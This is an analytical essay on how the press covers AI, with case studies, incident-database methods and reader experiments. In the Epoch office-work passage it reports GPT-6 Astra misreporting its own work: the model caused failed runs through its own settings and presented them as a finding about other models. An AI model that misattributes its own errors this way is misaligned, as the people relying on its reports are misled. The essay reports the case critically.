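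Business interests could plausibly reach the news pages in these ways, but the article is a commentary and doesn't estimate how much they change coverage. The Wall Street Journal was already the most favourable of Vicsek and colleagues' three newspapers before ChatGPT existed, so its later partnership with OpenAI can't be the original reason. Its business readership is a more likely one. Testing whether such deals affect coverage would require comparing how coverage changed at outlets that signed one with how it changed over the same months at outlets that didn't.

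### Whether warnings are advertising

AI companies also talk about danger. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. The next month, technology figures and AI experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, then released a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

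Bareis argues that such warnings were part of the hype. A company that says its product might become powerful enough to threaten civilisation is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning attracts attention, and the company gives up little by making it if it doesn't have to change anything. Bareis points out that the people responsible for building the systems were among those stressing catastrophic risk, and that none of the companies paused. Vicsek and colleagues mention the term "doomsday hype" for this combination of very high expectations and predicted catastrophe, although they found only a few references to human extinction in the articles they studied from before ChatGPT.

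Critics of AI can also make it seem more capable than it is. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* notes that they, like developers, describe AI systems in magical or superhuman terms. An activist who warns that an algorithm can read people's minds is repeating the vendor's claims about it, even if the activist wants it banned.

A related complaint is about what talk of extinction crowds out. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose work Nielsen describes, calls this kind of journalism "AI panic" and says it diverts attention from present harms such as discrimination, inequality and AI's environmental damage. Bareis adds misinformation and the concentration of ownership. Such a diversion is possible because front pages have limited space. But total AI coverage grew several-fold after ChatGPT's release, so coverage of present and future dangers could both have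 grown. To show that one displaced the other, researchers would need to count each separately.

The companies' failure to pause is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because a company that believes its own warnings may still continue if it expects its rivals to overtake it. Bareis quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, making a similar point, that Google had to compete once Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine. This doesn't excuse the companies, but their conduct is consistent with both sincere and insincere warnings.

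The larger problem for the marketing argument is that many of the people giving warnings have no product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor and fellow pioneer of the field, signed both public statements and described his concerns to the US Senate. Bareis lists both men with the heads of Microsoft, Google and Meta as prominent technology figures, which hides the difference in what they stand to gain. Independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, also issue warnings. Their warnings are easier to check than an executive's remark because evaluators can describe what a model did and under what conditions.

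One of Bareis's own examples also counts against the marketing argument. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind one of the best-known warnings of AI catastrophe, helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made large AI companies legally liable for catastrophic harms. Big technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the governor vetoed it. If such warnings were only advertising, it is hard to see why the group would want companies to be liable for the harms it warned about.

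A defender of the marketing argument can answer that independence is a matter of degree. Former employees may still own shares or be starting rival organisations. Some safety groups get money from people who made fortunes in technology, and Bareis mentions Open Philanthropy, whose main funder co-founded Facebook. Evaluators often need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement.

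These are reasons to give a warning less weight, but not to treat it as false. How much weight it deserves depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real. If $D$ means that the danger is real and $W$ that the person warns of it, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)} \times \frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not }D)}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain danger is real. An executive who likes publicity might be 80 percent likely to warn of it if it is real and 60 percent likely if it isn't, so the executive's warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 25 percent. An engineer who would lose a good job by speaking out might be 30 percent likely to warn of it if it is real and 5 percent likely if it isn't, so the engineer's warning should raise the estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

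The calculation for the engineer assumes that the reader had this person in mind beforehand, but newspapers report on whoever resigns. If each of a company's 1,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving with a public warning even when there is no danger, the chance that at least one will do so is 63 percent. One such resignation is therefore weak evidence by itself. Five would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of five or more is only about 0.4 percent if the employees decide independently. However, colleagues who resign together have usually talked first, so their decisions may not be independent.

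## Comparing coverage with the record of capabilities and harms

A story can be true even if it comes from a company with something to sell, and independent critics can be wrong. To judge whether coverage was accurate, we have to compare what journalists reported with what AI systems could do at the time.

Each case below compares what was reported, and when, with what the public evidence supported on that date and what the record showed about a year later or shows now. Checking the evidence available at the time guards against hindsight. "This product failed" and "AI is failing" need very different evidence, and several of these stories went from the first claim to the second.

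### Watson and the Erdős problems

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM soon promoted it as an aid for doctors. Two years later, Wired's British edition reported that Watson was better than doctors at diagnosing cancer. The story relied on a claim by an executive at WellPoint, a health insurer working with IBM, that Watson had correctly diagnosed lung cancer in 90 percent of tests, compared with 50 percent for doctors.

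The evidence in 2013 supported a much weaker claim. The quiz had shown that Watson could find facts in a large body of text, and the 90 percent figure came from a source with a stake in Watson, not from a published clinical trial. Later studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors, which can show that it imitated them well but not that it outperformed them.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before it entered clinical use, according to a University of Texas audit released in 2017. The next year, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which specialists had identified unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in 2022. The 2013 story was therefore overstated given the evidence available at the time, as well as in hindsight.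 But Watson's failure is weak evidence about later medical systems that work differently.

The second overstatement lasted only a few days. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and it was hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, so Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting them on a website in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had helped find solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

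Sellke's wording was accurate, unlike Weil's. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

This overstatement came more from the company than from the press. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) presented the claim together with Bloom's correction, as did eWeek and The Decoder. Bloom had called the post a "misrepresentation", which The Decoder misquoted as "misinterpretation".

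Some coverage then made the opposite mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". A false announcement is a good reason to distrust whoever made it, but weak evidence about how fast the technology is improving. Finding a forgotten proof in scattered papers with inconsistent terminology is also a useful ability. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly through this kind of search.

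AI systems soon began solving open Erdős problems as well. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Neel Somani used the model to solve one a few months after Weil's post, and that the mathematician Terence Tao called it perhaps the most unambiguous case so far. Someone looking back from late 2026 who checked only whether AI could solve such problems would wrongly conclude that Weil had been right.

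### Disappointment in 2021–22 and August 2024

Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment rhetoric than hype rhetoric in American newspapers from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Around 2020, Cross had already reported in an Economist article, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, that many people felt AI had failed to deliver. The consultancies PwC and McKinsey had forecast that AI would add $16 trillion and $13 trillion, respectively, to the world economy by 2030.

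Journalists had good evidence that particular products, above all Watson and self-driving cars, had disappointed. The evidence about the field as a whole was much more encouraging. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, and programmers were using GitHub's Copilot to write code.

Even specialists underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published professional forecasters' predictions for MATH, a test of competition problems for school students. They expected the best AI score to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50 percent. I would therefore not call the press careless for failing to foresee ChatGPT. Its avoidable mistake was to judge other AI products by the ones that failed.

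In August 2024, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* supported its title with two recent figures. Shares in the Western companies leading AI had fallen 10 percent from their July peak, and the US Census Bureau found that about 5 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than earlier that year. In *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, Goldman (2024) described that week's change of mood as painful but not a bad thing.

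The Economist described investors' mood that August fairly, but it was too gloomy about what would follow. A few weeks later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. By the next August, the share of companies using AI in the Census Bureau's survey had almost doubled, to nearly 10 percent. Share prices and company adoption hadn't measured what the systems could do, and a dip of a few tenths of a percentage point was weak evidence even about adoption. The Economist also wrote that AI could still revolutionise the world, and its finding that few technologies complete the hype cycle doesn't depend on what AI did next.

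### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after months of promises, and many commentators took it as a sign that progress was stalling. Much of the disappointment depended on which older model they compared it with. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software, OpenAI reported these scores:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30.8% |
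| o3 | April 2025 | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% |

GPT-5 scored about 6 points higher than o3, which was four months older, and 44 points higher than a model fifteen months older. People who had used o3 could reasonably find GPT-5 underwhelming. But companies were now releasing models more often, so each release brought a smaller improvement even if progress over a year was just as fast. OpenAI also weakened its case by presenting the scores in a chart with bars of the wrong height.

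Later that month, news spread of an MIT report that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. The report, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), came from Project NANDA, an MIT group that works on software for connecting AI agents. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

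The sample of 52 organisations was not random, and it is small for such a precise figure. If the 5 percent who succeeded came from the interviews, they were two or three organisations. Even if the sample had been random and included three successes, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent.

The percentage also had the wrong base. For tools built for a specific task, the report gave 60 percent of organisations as having evaluated one, 20 percent as having reached a pilot and 5 percent as having put one into successful use. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore

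$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

so three-quarters had failed to get that far, not 95 percent. Success required a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which excluded modest gains. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report gave a much higher figure, with 40 percent of organisations having put one into use.

The report recommended AI agents that learn from use, which is close to the group's own work, so negative reports about AI can also come from people with an interest in an alternative. This doesn't show that company pilots were going well, and 75 percent is still a high failure rate. But the evidence did not support the headline, and it concerned how companies bought and introduced the tools more than what the models could do. The stories also appeared while the press was reporting that generative AI had entered Gartner's trough, so readers could easily mistake several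 weak signals for a single strong one.

### Proofs and office work in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Place $n$ points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Let $u(n)$ be the largest number of such pairs that any arrangement can have. Erdős conjectured that $u(n)$ grows barely faster than $n$ itself. In exact terms, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

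$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The model proved that this fails for some fixed $\varepsilon$, however large $n$ becomes. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* contrasts OpenAI's care this time with Weil's post, and reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought such a discovery would have seemed laughable even a month earlier.

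The people who doubted in August 2025 that AI would get much better were proved wrong about mathematics within a year. They have a stronger case on ordinary office work. That October, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

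The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own settings had caused them.

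Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none met the staff standard. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record on Epoch's index of benchmark results (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on that index but averaged 65 percent on the office tasks, compared with 82 percent for Fable 5.2.

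The verdict was the same in both months although the best score had risen by 17 points. A pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is

$$0.65^{10} \approx 0.013 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.82^{10} \approx 0.14$$

so the second model would produce acceptable work about ten times as often and still usually fail.

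Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. This makes sense if the purpose is to find out what remains difficult, but if testers drop each task once a model can do it, they will keep finding that no model passes any task. A newspaper that reported the November result without mentioning the removed task would understate what AI could already do at Epoch.

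The proofs and the office results are consistent. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, while a good graphic depends on judging what readers will understand. In November 2026, a journalist could have written either a triumphant or a disappointed article using only true statements.

### Why these cases give no error rate

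The cases show that coverage has both overstated and understated AI. They can't show which error is more common, because they were chosen for claims that were famous or turned out badly, which leaves out accurate reports on minor products.

Tao warned that in mathematics, too, people rarely publish an AI system's failures, while its successes go viral. When Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven collected attempts on Erdős problems, including failed ones, they found a success rate of only 1 to 2 percent.

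Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) avoid this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, all of them open in August 2026. Each AI system had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or about two problems that mathematicians had not solved when Bloom chose them.

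Researchers could study news in the same way. They could randomly sample, say, 200 claims about AI's abilities from one year's articles and have experts judge each against the evidence available at the time, without knowing what happened later. If they judged 30 to be overstated, the estimated rate of overstatement would be 15 percent, give or take 5 points. Until somebody does this, there isn't enough evidence to say confidently that the press mostly hypes AI or mostly dismisses it.

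### Which harms the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how often journalists write about different kinds of AI harm. It covered 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that each reported at least one negative effect of AI. About half (50.6 percent) covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception. A third covered legal harms and violations of rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental damage in 1.9 percent.

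So even if talk of extinction crowded out some coverage of present harms, as critics complain, it did not dominate this sample.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms, and it put about 15 percent of a test sample into clearly wrong categories. They kept only six of their 12 categories because GPT-4o performed too poorly on the others. The gap between 50 and 7 percent is too large for such errors to explain, but smaller differences are less reliable. For instance, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones.

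The same three researchers compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, where GPT-4o classified harms much more accurately. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles and 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. For the United States, they also sorted outlets by political leaning. The table shows the percentage of articles that mentioned each kind of harm in the outlets at each end of the political range.

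| Harm | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but the two sides meant different things by it. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage programs that discriminated against Black and other minority applicants, and on the arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a false face-recognition match. Two readers could therefore both tell a pollster that they worry about AI discrimination but have opposite concerns in mind.

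The two studies cover the same period and draw on the same news index, GDELT, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both also miss much of the paywalled press. In the six-country study, the researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they had found.

Right-leaning American outlets contributed only about 460 articles, a small part of the sample, but the differences by political leaning suggest that editors' choices affect which harms get covered, since outlets in the same country report on much the same events. Differences between countries are harder to interpret. South African journalists may write more about AI and inequality because inequality concerns them more, or because AI does more economic harm there. Deciding between these explanations requires a record of the harms themselves.

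### Incident databases built from news

An incident database is the obvious place to look for a record of AI harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that distinguishes incidents, in which AI caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including fake images and video, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes took a growing share of coverage, others came and went, and others declined. A theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises, as with AI's share of all news.

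Total counts have risen steeply. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55 percent increase, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's separate monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 incidents a month in 2025, roughly a tenth of the OECD's usual total, so the number of AI incidents depends heavily on who counts them and whether they include hazards.

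Both databases get most of their cases from the news. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then decide whether each AI-related event is an incident, a hazard or neither. If $H$ is the number of harms that occur and $r$ is the share that reach the database, the number recorded is $R = rH$. Between two years,

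$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{r_2}{r_1} \times \frac{H_2}{H_1}$$

A 55 percent rise in recorded incidents could mean that harms rose by 55 percent, or that harms fell by 22 percent while reporters became twice as likely to cover each one.

The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents have increased in number but remained a stable share of all AI-related news events. This could have happened because AI use, harm and coverage all grew together, or because reporters wrote more about AI. The share can't measure danger per use of AI, because it divides incidents by AI-related news events rather than by the number of times people used AI.

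A scandal that stays in the news for weeks could also be counted as several incidents. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and warns that articles published after that are likely to be misclassified as a separate event, although a later step merges some duplicates. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases, so a jump in recorded incidents around that date may come from the change.

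Comparing coverage with these databases is therefore circular. For example, AI might enable 1,000 scams and also cause officials to refuse 1,000 people benefits they are owed. If reporters cover 5 percent of the scams but only 0.5 percent of the refusals, because a fake video of a celebrity makes a better story than a mistaken letter, the database will hold 50 scams and five refusals. A researcher who finds that scams make up 91 percent of both news stories and database entries may conclude that the press covers the two harms in proportion to how often they occur, even though they are equally common.

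The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that news coverage affects what it records, writing that scams using deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people, are prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". TIME reported that deepfake video incidents since 2023 had outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation combined. That doesn't show that the older systems became safer. The six-country study is even more circular, because nine of its 40 search terms came from articles in the AI Incident Database.

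A count of incidents also leaves out their size. TIME cites an estimate that, after an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A database could count this as one incident, the same as a single bad answer from a chatbot.

Breaking the circle takes records that don't depend on reporters. American regulators already require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. A second list would also help to estimate how many harms both lists miss. If the first list has $n_1$ harms, the second has $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both, the estimated total is

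$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If 200 harms appeared in the news, 50 in court records and 10 in both, the estimated total would be about 1,000, five times the number in the news. The formula assumes that harms that reach court are no more likely than others to make the news. In practice, trials attract reporters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both lists would also miss people who never learn that a program was the reason they were refused something.

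## Experiments that show people AI stories and measure their beliefs

Ordinary surveys give only weak evidence of how the news affects people's beliefs about AI. In a panel survey, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found that people's use of technology news predicted changes in their support for AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). The news may have changed their minds, or people who were already becoming more supportive of AI may have started reading more about it.

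An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who reads what. They randomly assign each participant to a story or a set of headlines, and usually have a control group that reads nothing about the subject. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, how much it worries them and whether they support rules against it. Since chance formed the groups, they should be alike on average before the reading, and the estimated effect of the story is simply

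$$\hat\beta = \bar{Y}_{\text{story}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average answer. Few researchers on this subject work this way. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and only 12.4 percent on survey experiments.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

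One set of experiments tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Nature made this complaint in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, concludes that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and calls for serious discussion of actual risks. The UK House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that such a distraction might occur because stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, though that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

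The complaint that warnings about extinction distract from AI's immediate harms can mean that politicians and editors give less time and space to bias and misinformation, or that readers worry less about these harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about readers in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

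Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each study had four groups. One read about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits, each in five headlines with their opening lines. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

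In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three measures. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

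| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
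| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck alone, so they raised the p-values to compensate.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 people in 100 moved up one point and the other 72 didn't change their answers.

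If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in Study 2 fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger Study 3, the same rating rose slightly. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. Similar calculations for the other two ten-point ratings of immediate harm in Study 3 also rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Study 3 is therefore good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't noticeably reduce concern about present harms.

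I would still give Study 2 some weight. Its impact result differs from Study 3's by about half a point, more than chance would usually produce. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, whereas people in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might have affected the results.

In Study 3, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both as about equal, even though the existential harms included human extinction. Many participants may have used the impact scale only to indicate that a harm would be serious.

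*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", and notes that Hoes had dismissed extinction fears as "sci-fi doom" on social media. Any bias Hoes had would therefore have worked against the result. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

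The cautious version is right, because the experiments don't test the claim about politicians and editors. If an editor has room for one AI story and chooses extinction over a biased hiring program, readers miss the hiring story. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, but the effects in the table come from a comparison with people who read nothing. Ratings also don't force a choice. A minister can rate both dangers nine out of ten and still have time to act on only one. So the results are strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people dismiss bias, but almost no evidence against the House of Lords' worry about policymakers.

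### Stories of progress and stories of danger

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) compared hopeful and frightening descriptions of AI in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. One group read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

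Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant.

Bingaman and colleagues give that gap as 0.17 standard deviations, which is hard to picture. If opinions follow a bell curve, and exactly half of the people who read the frightening sentence are above some level of support, then the share of the hopeful group above that level is

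$$\Phi(0.17) \approx 0.57$$

where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a bell curve lying below a given point. The choice of sentence therefore moves about 7 people in 100 across the line. For a line far from the middle, where fewer people are close to changing sides, it would move fewer.

Pictures had no clear effect by themselves but mattered in combination with the text. Average support was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who saw the frightening sentence with images of murderous AIs from films.

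Longer texts don't necessarily persuade people more. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 people in Germany a short mock newspaper article, either favourable or unfavourable, about robots that work beside people in factories. Readers easily noticed the slant: their ratings of how positive the article was differed by 69 percent of the scale. Their opinions of the robots differed much less. Perceived benefits averaged 64.8 percent of the scale after the favourable article and 62.8 after the unfavourable one, and overall value averaged 60.0 and 56.8. The gap in perceived risk was 5.6 points. (The printed risk averages are higher after the favourable article, apparently because the scores measure safety.)

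Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found that a frame's effect can depend on wording. In their first experiment, 862 Germans read about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Stressing progress instead of risk raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale when the article described the chatbot in plain terms. The effect almost disappeared when the article described the chatbot as precise and objective, like a machine, or as warm and empathetic, like a person.

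In their second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about a different subject. The hopeful article raised trust in the chatbot by only 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps trying a chatbot outweighs what people have just read about AI, but the article also covered a different topic this time, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of using a chatbot. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, offers the idea some support. Using generative AI did not make participants feel more at risk, and it improved their attitudes towards the technology.

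The largest shift was measured at a public event, not in an experiment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI that develops unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. The shift was smaller among those who already knew more about the subject. But there was no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, while most newspaper readers are less interested in it and spend less time on it.

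### Human-like language, forecasts and expert agreement

Critics of hype often blame language that makes AI sound human, such as saying a program "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' views. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got versions with human-like language, and half got versions without. Another group read unedited texts about AI catastrophe, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. After exclusions, 815 people remained.

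The researchers used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for no effect as well as for an effect:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{effect})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the answers are ten times as probable if the text has an effect as if it has none, and 0.1 means that they are ten times as probable if it has none. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. People gave much the same answers to questions about losing control of AI, replacing workers and responsibility for harm whichever version they read.

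The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the packet was about catastrophe. Their views on AI replacing workers hardly changed. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, so some of the change could come from taking a second survey right after reading warnings that the researchers had obviously chosen.

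On this evidence, an article's subject matters more than whether its verbs make AI sound human. Silva Luna and colleagues did find that machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points in the risk version of their article, but they asked about one chatbot, while Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general.

Explaining AI plainly may also help. In research with 8,255 American adults, the FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) tested several definitions of AI. The institute reports that 21 percent of participants said their understanding had changed after reading a definition, and that the two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. However, people saying their understanding has changed is weaker evidence than people answering factual questions better.

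Forecasts that AI will soon replace workers seem to have little effect on people's worry or policy views. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of Americans that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. A control group got no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, among the 2,440 participants, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, possibly because people found it more believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income. The university's headline goes too far, since people may already be worried even if forecasts barely change how much they worry.

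Agreement among experts may be more persuasive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. But readers of real AI news often see experts contradict each other, and experiments on consensus messages can't show how readers respond to that disagreement.

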